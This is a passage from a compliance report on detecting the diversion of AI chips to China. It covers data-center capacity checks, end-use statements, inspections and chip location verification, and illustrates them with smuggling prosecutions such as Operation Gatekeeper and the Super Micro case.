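| GB200 NVL72 rack | 83 racks, 5,976 chips | 64 racks, 4,608 chips |

These counts are upper limits, since network switches and storage also need power. At $250,000 each, 980 H100 servers would cost $245 million. Fewer Blackwell chips fit into the same 10 megawatts, but each has more than twice the computing power by the export rules' measure, so the Blackwell site is more powerful overall.

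A data center above 10 megawatts warrants scrutiny, but its size alone is not suspicious, since some AI data centers now use hundreds of megawatts. A seller who asks about remote customers only at sites above 10 megawatts could miss sites well over the threshold in the remote-access rule of November 2026. A data center can reach that threshold with just under 1 megawatt of H100 servers, or about 0.6 megawatts of B200 servers.

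### Documents that prove capacity

BIS recommends getting a written attestation from the data center that it has the infrastructure for the servers and that the end user is authorized to operate there. Confirming authorization matters because a front company could name a real data center with plenty of spare power where it has rented no space, and a seller who checked only the facility would miss this.

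An attestation is worth less when the buyer runs the data center itself, because the buyer is vouching for its own site. BIS also recommends visiting the site or using independent certified auditors. Before doing either, a seller can ask for documents that other companies issued or signed.

| Document | What it should show | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility agreement | Site address, maximum load and the date when power starts | Call the utility's large-customer office, with the buyer's written consent |
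| Colocation contract | Tenant's name, hall, kilowatts reserved and start date | Call the data-center operator on a number found independently |
| Cooling design | Kilowatts of heat removed, and whether by air or liquid | Ask the engineering firm that signed the drawings, and look up the engineer's license |
| Network order | Switches, cables and an outside connection sized for the servers | Ask the equipment supplier and the telecom carrier for the order's status |

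Sellers should pay more attention to whether the network order fits the buyer's stated use. A DGX H100 has eight fast ports for exchanging data with other servers during training, so 200 servers have 1,600. Connecting them all at full speed takes about 75 switches with 64 ports each, along with thousands of cables. A buyer that has ordered no switches can't carry out a plan to train large models, but renting out servers one at a time takes a much simpler network.

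The seller also needs to ask how much of the capacity is still free. A buyer could show the same genuine 200-kilowatt contract to four sellers and order 15 servers from each. The contract would look sufficient to each seller, but the 60 servers together need about 612 kilowatts. Only the data-center operator, or a buyer willing to disclose its other orders, can tell the seller whether the capacity is already committed.

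A working data center leaves traces outside the buyer's paperwork. In the United States, local governments often publish building permits, and state regulators publish many permits for large backup generators. Satellite pictures may show cooling equipment and a substation. Internet registries record which organizations hold blocks of network addresses, and PeeringDB, a public database, lists many networks and the buildings where they connect. A tenant in a colocation center may appear in none of these sources, because its landlord holds the permits and may also supply the network addresses, so the red flag for a tenant is having no contract with a landlord.

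The order from Calder Ridge, the invented buyer, would exceed its data-center capacity. Its 48 B200 servers need about 690 kilowatts. Suppose the Fort Worth operator also says, with Calder Ridge's permission, that it quoted for 200 kilowatts. Even if Calder Ridge accepted that quote, it could run only 13 of the 48 servers.

### When an honest buyer's numbers don't match

Many honest buyers probably fail the capacity test on the day they order, because a company may have to reserve chips a year before its building is ready, and a new grid connection can take several years.

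For a site under construction, the seller can ask the utility and the builder for their schedules and compare both with the delivery date. It is ordinary for servers to arrive a month before the site has power. If they will arrive a year early, the buyer should explain where it will store them and why it wants to buy machines that will lose value in storage. The seller can also offer to deliver later. A genuine operator may welcome this, but a buyer who insists on taking everything at once for an unfinished building gives the seller another reason to ask questions.

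Staged delivery deals with much of the remaining risk. A buyer with a 200-kilowatt lease and an option to expand to 2 megawatts can take 19 servers now and the rest as the landlord switches on more power. The seller confirms each increase with the landlord before shipping the next batch.

Resellers don't need a data center, and BIS's suggested questions list stock and resale among the possible uses. For these buyers, the seller can compare the order with past sales. If a distributor sold 300 servers last year and wants 50 for stock, it is buying two months' supply. If it sold only six, it probably has a particular customer in mind, and the seller should apply the capacity test to that customer's site.

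Companies that lease their data-center halls cause another kind of false alarm. The landlord holds the electricity account, so the utility has no record of the company, and the property records show someone else's name. A company replacing old machines may also seem to have no spare power until it switches them off. In each case, a call to the landlord usually resolves the question.

### Orders split among several buyers

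Sellers make both comparisons one buyer at a time. If ten companies each order ten H100 servers, each company needs about 100 kilowatts and $2.5 million, which is plausible for a small cloud company or a research group. If one person controls all ten companies, the real order is for 100 servers, and no seller has asked where the combined megawatt of computing will run.

The public cases include something similar. Janford's alleged operators ordered through at least two American companies and from several vendors. In the Texas investigation that led to Hao Global, the Justice Department alleges that others obtained chips through straw purchasers and intermediaries. Two other defendants, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China reported on the case.

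To test the combined order of related customers, the seller can search its records for buyers that share a payer, delivery address, phone number, officer, freight forwarder or named end user. It then adds up their orders over several months, including quotes and canceled purchases, and compares the total with the capacity that the whole group has documented. US banks must similarly add up a customer's cash deposits on the same day when deciding whether the total passes the $10,000 reporting limit.

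As with shared addresses, a rare link, such as one Hong Kong company paying several start-ups' invoices, is stronger evidence than a common one. But several weak links can add up. Five new buyers that use one forwarder, ask for the same unusual server configuration and contact the seller within the same two weeks are worth reviewing together, even if their owners appear to be different people.

Groups of linked buyers can also be legitimate. A university's departments may order separately but share a delivery dock, and one leasing company may pay for dozens of unrelated customers. A linked group is therefore a reason to ask where all the servers will run. The university can point to its machine room, and the leasing company can name a site for each customer.

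The method works only if someone holds the relevant records in one place. A seller can't see orders placed with its competitors, and competition and privacy law may limit what sellers can tell each other about customers. The chip maker, however, can group buyers across all its distributors if they report the final customer for each sale. Investigators can combine sales records with bank records, as they apparently did with Janford, but usually after at least some of the chips have gone.

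## Reading end-use statements and order papers

The buyer signs an end-use statement declaring who will use the chips, where, and for what purpose. A dishonest buyer can lie in it, but the seller can check a claim about a named company at a street address more easily than a general assurance. The buyer also has to keep the lie consistent with the order, the payment and the shipping papers.

### What to ask for

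In its May 2025 guidance, BIS listed information and assurances that can help prevent diversion. It did not prescribe a form, and it said the list was not meant to replace statements that sellers already use.

BIS suggests that the end-use statement include the end user's name and the addresses needed for the address check, along with the customer's contact details, website, line of business and role in the sale. It should also list the headquarters of the customer and the end user (or of their ultimate parent companies), and the items, with the classification codes that determine which export controls apply. A named person signs and dates the statement, giving their title, phone number and email address.

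The customer also has to state whether it will use the chips itself, keep them in stock, resell them to a named buyer, rent out computing power over a network, or follow some other plan, which it must describe. A distributor buying for stock can't name an end user yet, and an honest one will say so. The seller can ask it to collect the same statement from whoever buys the servers later. BIS calls passing on the requirements "flow-down", and the assurances include a promise to do it.

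The assurance that BIS suggested for cloud providers needs updating. In the 2025 wording, a provider attests that it does not give companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country access to chips for training AI models. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also counts companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries, and it isn't limited to training. A Malaysian operator could rent 100 servers with eight H100s each to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, which uses them to run a chatbot. The operator could truthfully sign the 2025 wording and still exceed the new rule's threshold. A seller should ask how much computing power customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those countries will get in total, whatever they use it for.

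BIS's list has no line for who is paying, so a seller should add one.

### A vague statement and a checkable one

Suppose the seller sends these questions to Calder Ridge and Pellworth Cloud, two invented companies that have each ordered 48 B200 servers.

| Question | Calder Ridge's answer | Pellworth's answer | Who could confirm Pellworth's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | "Calder Ridge and its clients" | Pellworth Cloud, Inc., of Denver, which will operate all 48 servers | The data-center operator |
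| Installation address | "Data centers in the United States" | Hall 2 of a named data center in Aurora, Colorado, with 750 kilowatts reserved from March 1 | The data-center operator |
| Activity | "AI and cloud services" | Renting out computing power; a named hospital group has reserved half of it for a year | The hospital group |
| Headquarters | "Houston, Texas" | Denver; no parent company; the two founders hold 70 percent of the shares | The lender or the investors' lawyers |
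| Items | "GPU servers" | 48 servers, with model number and classification code | The seller, from its own order |
| Chinese-owned users | "No prohibited users" | None at present, with a customer list open to an auditor | An auditor, as of the day of the audit |
| Later transfers | "Will comply with all applicable laws" | Will tell the seller before moving any server out of Hall 2 | Nobody in advance |
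| Signature | A signature and the word "Manager" | Name, finance director, direct line, email address and date | Pellworth's switchboard, on a number found independently |

Most of Calder Ridge's answers could be true, but they don't name anyone the seller could contact to check them. "Data centers in the United States" could mean the Fort Worth site, whose operator says there is no contract, or many others. The answer about headquarters is more serious because the seller asked for the ultimate parent, and Calder Ridge's own ownership chart leads to a company in Shenzhen.

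Nobody can confirm Pellworth's promise about later transfers when it signs. The promise is still worth having because, if the servers leave, the data center can report the move and the seller will then have grounds to stop supporting them.

Vague statements are common among honest companies too. A salesperson may fill in the form in a hurry, or a lawyer may prefer general wording. The seller can return the form with specific questions, and will usually learn much more from the second version.

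### Refusals and signatures

A buyer's refusal to attest to where its servers will run is a possible red flag, because an honest operator already knows the address and loses little by writing it down. A front must either decline or sign a false claim that the seller can check. Signing also carries legal risk, because the EAR prohibits lying to another company to bring about an export, as well as lying to BIS.

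Some honest buyers refuse to give these details. A data center's location may be confidential, and a cloud provider may be unable to vouch for the parent company of every small customer. But these buyers can normally offer an alternative, such as giving the address to the seller's compliance officer under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer can reasonably qualify a statement about its customers' owners with "to the best of our knowledge", but if it qualifies its own installation address that way, the seller has reason to ask what the buyer doesn't know.

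A signature shows who made a claim but not whether the claim is true. It is mainly useful later, when an investigator or a court needs to know what the buyer told the seller. A seller trying to resolve a red flag learns almost nothing from a second signature by the same person and needs confirmation from someone else.

The seller should also check who signed the end-use statement. Resellers often fill in the form for their customers, so a "statement from the end user" may come from someone who has never worked for that company. The seller can call the end user and ask whether it knows about the order.

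### Comparing the papers with each other

Accounting departments routinely compare the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice before they pay a supplier. An export check also covers the end-use statement, the export filing, and the identities of the payer and the consignee.

The export filing, called Electronic Export Information, is a declaration to the US government. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, says the exporter or its agent must file one for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a license. Knowingly filing false information is a federal crime. The seller does not file one for a domestic sale. When a foreign buyer arranges the shipping, the buyer's agent files it, and the seller may have to ask for a copy.

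| Contradiction | Who is placed to see it | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The end user in the statement differs from the one in the order or export filing | Seller, freight forwarder | Two companies in the same group |
| The payer is neither the buyer nor the end user | Seller; for payments to a reseller, the reseller's bank | A parent, lender or leasing company is paying |
| The declared user is in the United States, but the goods go to an export warehouse | Carrier, warehouse | The warehouse also stores domestic freight |
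| The export filing gives a different product or a much lower value than the invoice | Freight forwarder, customs | A clerk chose the wrong code |
| The labels or weight don't fit the description | Warehouse, carrier, customs | Plain outer boxes, to deter thieves |
| Nobody from the end user takes part in the deal | Seller | A reseller is handling the order |

Discrepancies in the product description deserve the least tolerance. A shipper may have good reason to keep the word "Nvidia" off the outside of a box, but that doesn't justify leaving it off the invoice or declaring a different product to customs. Differences in company names are much more common and usually harmless, because large groups often order through one subsidiary and pay through another.

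No single party holds all the evidence. The seller has the end-use statement and the order, the bank has the payment record, and the warehouse has the boxes.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation, led to guilty pleas from Hao Global, the once-dormant Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu. The U.S. Department of Justice values the exports and attempted exports at at least $160 million.

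Hsu gave Lenovo two false accounts of who would use the chips. For his October 2024 order of 60 baseboards, he named a user in the United States. The Wire China, drawing on his plea agreement, reports that he later ordered 300 more baseboards, carrying 2,400 chips, for $55.6 million, and said they were for an AI company in Thailand.

A reseller can have customers in two countries, so the change alone was weak evidence. But a user in Thailand meant someone would export the chips. Lenovo could have asked who the exporter was and requested a statement from the Thai company itself. Lenovo describes its business with Hao Global as a standard domestic sale to a customer that falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

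The payments were harder for Lenovo to interpret. On January 15, 2025, Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on the $55.6 million order. Lenovo would have seen only a payment from its own customer. Hao Global's bank could see the money arrive and leave. If it had asked what the money was for, it would have learned that a Hong Kong logistics company was paying for chips supposedly meant for a Thai AI company.

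In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta stopped a shipment from that order. CyberScoop reports that the shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information". Hsu then turned to warehouses around New York.

On March 14, Hao Global had more chips collected from Lenovo's distribution center, and they reached a New York warehouse the next day. According to O'Neill, the company running the warehouse could see that the request to receive them had come from a logistics company in China. Its orders typically listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents, which such paperwork would normally include. The logistics company also sent "engineers" to test and inspect each shipment, and every shipment then went to the same shipping company's warehouse in New York.

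According to O'Neill, the engineers' real job was to replace Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", which investigators believe is a fake company. The export filings called the goods "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". At the price Hsu had agreed with Lenovo, one baseboard cost about $185,000. A freight forwarder who saw the original invoice could hardly have mistaken that for the price of an adapter, and any forwarder could have asked to see it.

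A representative of the warehouse company had watched at least one inspection, seen that the goods were marked "Nvidia" and taken photographs. On May 10, 2025, the representative told agents in an interview that 14 pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. Two days later agents, one of them undercover, saw people relabeling the chips there. The government then moved the chips to another warehouse. The people expecting the chips thought they had been robbed and paid $1 million into an account they did not know the government controlled.

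BIS also sent a detention notice to a man who said he was the owner's lawyer. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement by another BIS agent, Fox (2025) alleges that Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company, and several others then devised a false story about the ultimate customer to get the goods released. The allegation is a good reason to check the dates on documents. A contract or end-use statement from before the order is stronger evidence than one that first appears after somebody has asked questions, and emails or bank records from the time can show when it was really written.

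Covering Katy News reported that Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a reduced sentence. Courts often postpone sentencing for cooperating defendants until related trials end, so his February 2026 sentencing may have been delayed. The court docket should show whether it went ahead.

Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who is accused of directing the relabeling, have pleaded not guilty. President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell some of the same chips to China has complicated their trial. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to produce internal White House communications about that policy. A former supervisor of such cases, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, suggested that a Commerce Department licensing officer could testify that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time. On June 15, 2026, Hoyt withdrew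 the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

### The servers for a Thai buyer

In the pending case over servers for Thailand, the seller and the chip maker found the problem before anything shipped. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that in October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who ran a distribution company in Georgia, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware company on behalf of a Thai buyer. He allegedly signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not destined for China.

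CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a purchase order dated December 29, 2023, for 232 servers at $266,330 each, or $61,788,560 in total. It was probably a first installment of the larger order, though the Justice Department gives only the October figures. CRN says the seller was very likely Supermicro, which prosecutors have not accused of wrongdoing. In January 2024, English paid more than $20 million toward the servers.

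That month English asked the seller to add two men, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to an email thread about the coming compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company on the thread. According to CRN, Zheng's company was a Hong Kong firm that supposedly sold fitness electronics. Resellers often handle early correspondence for their customers, so an end user's absence means little at first, but it matters far more during a compliance review, whose main purpose is to establish who the end user is.

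In early February the chip maker, probably Nvidia, could not verify the end user in Thailand, so the seller put the order on hold and refunded the $20 million payment. The checks worked, but it would have been safer to make them before accepting the money.

In April 2024 English allegedly tried again with a different Thai company and another signed certification, but that deal also failed. The Justice Department describes an order for 500 servers, while CRN reports 500 H100 GPUs, which would fill only about 63 eight-chip servers. Either way, the seller's records would have shown the same reseller returning within three months with a new end user in the same country.

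In a message that CRN quotes, English told the others he wanted it in writing that nothing illegal was going on. This may help his defense, but prosecutors could also use it to argue that he suspected something. People may ask for written assurances mainly to protect themselves.

In March 2026, prosecutors filed complaints charging all three men with conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges. The allegations remain unproven.

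### Earthmade Computer

Earthmade Computer, of City of Industry, California, would have passed the line-of-business check that Janford Realtor should have failed. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, found that Earthmade's website offered a wide range of Supermicro-based servers and that the company appeared to resell Nvidia products.

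A grand jury indicted Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, on September 29, 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. He faces three counts: conspiracy to violate export law, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. According to MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others used Earthmade to buy more than $300 million worth of servers and send them to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore. Lui and the others allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents that named permissible end users and destinations.

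In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government. The charges do not depend on this allegation, because exporting the servers to any buyer in China would have required a license. Lui is presumed innocent.

Prosecutors allege that in January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, roughly $281,000 each, and arranged with a co-conspirator to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. They also allege that the packing list correctly showed that the servers contained controlled GPUs. A carrier comparing that list with the boxes would have found nothing wrong, and shipping them to Malaysia did not then require a license.

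The contradiction allegedly appeared two months later, when a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The manufacturer had no reason to see that email, but it could have asked the Malaysian recipient for an installation address and called the data center.

The manufacturers could also have asked who was paying Earthmade, which allegedly received more than $176 million between January and October 2024 from two Malaysian companies involved in the shipments. Kovar describes them as shipping companies. If so, they were unlikely to be the end users, and a bank or manufacturer that knew about the payments had good reason to ask whose money it was. Payments from ordinary technology distributors would look much more normal, but the seller would still need the names of the distributors' customers.

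The size of the business is another clue. At $281,000 each, $300 million buys about 1,070 servers. If each had eight H100s, together they would need about 11 megawatts, so Earthmade's customers should have been able to name some very large data centers. Each manufacturer might have seen only part of the total, but it could have added up its own sales to Earthmade.

### How the cases compare

In all three cases, an American reseller that stood to profit from the sale vouched for someone else. Hsu told Lenovo about users in Texas's export market and in the United States, English allegedly signed for two Thai companies, and Lui and others allegedly supplied papers about permissible users abroad. Each declared user was in a place where the chips could go without a license.

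| Case | Clearest visible sign | Who could see it | What stopped the shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Chips described as adapters; a Hong Kong logistics company paying | Freight forwarder, warehouse, bank | Agents detained some; others had already left |
| Thai buyer | No one from the end user on the emails | Seller | The chip maker could not verify the end user |
| Earthmade (alleged) | Large payments from two Malaysian companies | Bank; manufacturers, if they asked | Nothing, for the servers in the indictment |

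Checking product descriptions might have exposed Gatekeeper but would have missed Earthmade, where the one packing list that prosecutors describe was accurate. Checking who wrote the emails worked in the Thai case, but a better-organized front could have added a Thai employee to the thread. Fronts can also forge contracts, as the Justice Department (2025) alleges the Janford defendants did.

Under the license requirements that took effect in November 2026, BIS would review orders like these if the seller knew about the foreign user. It would not review Hsu's October order, because he declared a user in the United States.

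If a seller has only a reseller's statement about the end user, calling the end user is the most useful step and takes little time. The person who answers may be part of the scheme, so the seller can also ask the data-center operator whether the named company has rented space for the number of servers ordered. An operator independent of the buyer has less reason to lie.

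## Confirming installation and handling refusals of inspection

A call to the data center before the sale can confirm that the buyer has rented space, but not that the servers will go there or stay there. Checking that starts before the sale and continues for months after delivery. The first sign to check for is a customer who declines routine installation, training or maintenance, which is one of the older entries on BIS's general list of red flags.

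### Why AI servers need all three

Declining installation help or training is a stronger warning sign for AI servers than for many other products, such as printers, which an office can plug in itself. An eight-GPU server needs lifting equipment, high-capacity power circuits and carefully planned network cabling, and a mistake can be very expensive. Staff who have only run ordinary servers usually need training too, particularly if the new ones use liquid cooling.

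Maintenance is the hardest of the three to do without. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a cluster of 100 eight-GPU servers would suffer about 140 interruptions a year. A restart is enough to fix many of these, but some require a new part.

A front company has a reason to refuse installation by the seller's technician, who would have to know where the servers are. Experienced operators with their own technicians may also refuse, so the seller can ask who will install the servers, where and on what date, and then call the contractor or the data center to confirm.

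### Five checks, from the sale onward

The costs in this table are rough estimates for an order of a few dozen servers.

| Check | What it can confirm | Cost to the seller | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from the data center | The buyer may operate there, and the site can run the servers | An hour or two of staff time | Whether the servers will arrive; whether the person signing is honest |
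| Access terms in the sales contract | The buyer and its landlord have agreed to inspections | A few hours of a lawyer's time, and perhaps a lost sale | Whether they will keep the agreement |
| Site visit or independent audit | Particular servers were running there that day | A few thousand dollars for an employee's trip; perhaps tens of thousands for an auditor | Where the servers go next; who uses them remotely |
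| Unannounced return visit | The servers are still there | About the same again | The time between visits |
| Government end-use check | Officials with no stake in the sale have looked | Little beyond supplying records | Most shipments, because officials can visit only a few |

Even the auditor's fee is well under 1 percent of a $10 million order.

The seller should settle the access terms before the sale, while it still has leverage over the buyer. If the buyer is a tenant, the landlord has to agree as well, because a tenant can't promise access to someone else's building. The contract can let the seller choose the inspector, read serial numbers and return during the following year. It can also require the buyer to give notice before moving any server, and let the seller withhold later deliveries if the buyer blocks an inspection.

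Unannounced visits are rarely possible because data centers don't admit unexpected visitors. A right to visit on 24 or 48 hours' notice is more realistic and still leaves a buyer little time to bring back and reconnect several dozen heavy servers.

BIS makes end-use checks both before it decides on a license application (pre-license checks) and after the goods arrive (post-shipment verifications). In 2024 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and they covered all controlled goods. A seller can't order a check, but it can give BIS the serial numbers and delivery dates that make one worthwhile. BIS also needs the host government's cooperation. Under an October 2022 policy, if that government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company due to be checked on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can start moving the company to the Entity List.

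### The Super Micro case

The largest public case shows how a buyer can appear to pass an inspection. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer, the server maker that had also sold to ALX: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

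Prosecutors allege in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and finally to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers sold over a few weeks in April and May 2025 reached China.

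According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of helping Company-1 control what auditors could see, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that exaggerated Company-1's data-center capacity.

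In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were looking at non-working replicas in a rented warehouse and that the real servers had already gone to China. According to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department arranged its own post-shipment verification for December. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for the inspection on December 18, the day before it took place. Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

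Sun has since pleaded guilty. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a court docket that dates the plea to October 8, 2026, while EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to November 12. The original indictment charged each defendant with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Sun also pleaded guilty to a fourth count, conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). He must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on September 8, 2027.

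Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and has not appeared in court. Sun's plea settles his guilt, but the accusations against Liaw and Chang are still unproven.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said in March that the company had been deceived, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

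### Counting boxes and testing chips

The August count covered servers in a warehouse, so even an honest result would not have confirmed installation. At $250,000 each, the 2,107 servers cost more than $500 million, and they were supposedly in storage while newer models reduced their value. Running them would take at least 21 megawatts. The auditors could have asked which data center was going to house them, then called its operator about the lease.

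The total number of servers counted also needed explaining, because $2.5 billion buys roughly 6,000 to 10,000 eight-GPU servers, depending on the model. The audit may have been meant to cover only some of the purchases, but if it was meant to cover them all, most of the servers were missing from the count.

A seller needs to test working chips to confirm that the goods are the ones it sold, because a count shows only how many objects are present and someone could have attached the labels to other objects. Testing takes four steps.

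1. **Choose the servers from the sales record.** The inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines. Choosing among the boxes on display would never reveal a missing one.
2. **See each server run.** A short, demanding calculation should push an eight-H100 server's power draw toward 10 kilowatts, and the data center's own meter should show the increase.
3. **Read the identity from the hardware.** Nvidia's management software can report the serial numbers stored in a server's GPUs. The inspector compares them with the factory's records, not with the sticker.
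4. **Ask the chip to prove its identity.** The H100 and later data-center GPUs contain a secret key that can sign a random number chosen by the inspector. Nvidia's records show whether the signature came from a genuine chip. The server should be disconnected from outside networks during this test, so that a chip somewhere else can't answer for it.

The inspector can test a random sample of servers instead of all of them. If 10 percent of a buyer's 2,000 servers are missing, an inspector who asks for 29 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one that isn't there. At ten minutes per server, this takes about five hours. If every server is a replica, the first test will reveal it.

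The inspector should also confirm who is answering the questions by checking with the person's stated employer, such as the data center or a law firm. An engineer who runs the machines should be present, because legal staff usually can't answer technical questions, such as why a GPU failed last week.

Who arranges the inspection matters as much as the test. If the allegations are true, people who wanted the sales to continue influenced both the choice of auditor and the auditor's access. The compliance office should choose and pay the auditor, set the date and receive the report directly. Sales staff can attend to make introductions, but they shouldn't be able to declare an inspection complete.

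### The Keelung indictment

A prosecution in Taiwan concerns an inspection that apparently never took place. On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged eight people with forgery and breach of trust over the sale of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip. They charged a ninth person in a related case over money allegedly taken from a distributor. The charges are unproven.

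According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), Nvidia and Super Micro required buyers of these servers to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document the end user and agree not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, sales and technical staff from both companies also had to inspect the site.

The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, said it would install all 130 servers at a rented facility in Taiwan owned by Chief Telecom, a data-center company. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the facility lacked the electricity and network capacity for that many servers. At about 14 kilowatts each, they would have needed roughly 1.8 megawatts. An Nvidia distribution manager named Chang (not the Chang in the New York case) allegedly asked Nvidia to approve the order, claiming that the required verification was complete.

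Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached buyers in China. According to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the other 56 were supposed to go to a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers stopped them after noticing irregularities.

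Prosecutors charged people at nearly every point where someone might have objected, including the Nvidia manager, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, the chief executive of its distributor, a customs broker and a project manager at Chief Telecom. An attestation from that project manager would have looked independent, so for a large order, a seller can ask two departments of the data-center company for confirmation, such as the engineers who allocate power and the office that signs leases.

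A manager who approves the order should see evidence of the visit instead of a box marked "verified". The file could contain the serial numbers, a reading from the power meter and the name of the technician who took it. If the site is still empty, the technician can record the available power and the space set aside for the buyer.

Flying Tiger bought servers in three stages, of 2, 64 and 64. Prosecutors say all 66 from the first two stages went to China. If someone from outside the sales team had loofor those 66 first, the last 64 might never have left Super Micro. Releasing each delivery only after checking on the previous one limits the loss even when the first check fails.

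Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager. The head of Flying Tiger is at large and was not charged in August. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities. Super Micro described the two people from its branch as former employees and said their arrests resulted from its cooperation. EconoTimes reports that on November 30, Nvidia announced plans for a compliance officer who will report to both its chief executive and its board. Reporting directly to the board could help if local managers are the problem.

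### Support records and operating data

Between visits, a seller can look for signs of diversion in support requests, which often include a serial number, an error log and an address for the replacement part. If a company in Shenzhen requests support for a server sold to a different company in Johor, Malaysia, the seller has strong evidence that something is wrong. It should investigate before sending the part, since servicing goods after learning of a violation can also be a violation.

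A lack of repair requests is much weaker evidence, because a buyer may keep spares or pay another firm for repairs. Still, at Meta's failure rate, a buyer supposedly training models on 100 servers should be able to produce some record of repairs after a year. The seller can ask the repair firm for a list of serial numbers.

Operating data shows more, because servers routinely record their power use, temperature, workload and faults. An operator can share a summary of these records without revealing what the servers are computing. A landlord's electricity meter is less detailed but harder for a tenant to influence. It can show that a hall draws 500 kilowatts, but not which machines are using the power.

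In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that data-center operators can choose to install. It collects data from a group of GPUs and can report their location. Nvidia said it would publish the code that runs on customers' machines, and that the software could not control the GPUs. Reuters reported that the location feature would come first to Blackwell chips, which have stronger security features than chips of the H100's generation, and that Nvidia was looking at options for older chips.

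The software is voluntary, so a seller that wants to rely on its results has to make installation a condition of the sale. A front company that agrees to install it could still switch it off, so the contract should specify how long a GPU may go without reporting before the buyer has to explain.

### How a chip can show where it is

A location check can use the time a message takes to travel. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes placing trusted servers around the world. A server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay.

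No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance in kilometers = 150 × delay in milliseconds

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometers away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow response proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. But adding delay can only make a chip seem farther away, so a buyer can't use it to make a chip in Shenzhen seem to be in nearby Johor.

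The method is less useful close to China. Taipei is under 200 kilometers from the Chinese coast, so a server there could rule out the mainland only if the chip answered in little more than a millisecond. The method also depends on the key staying secret, because another device with a copy of it could answer in the chip's place.

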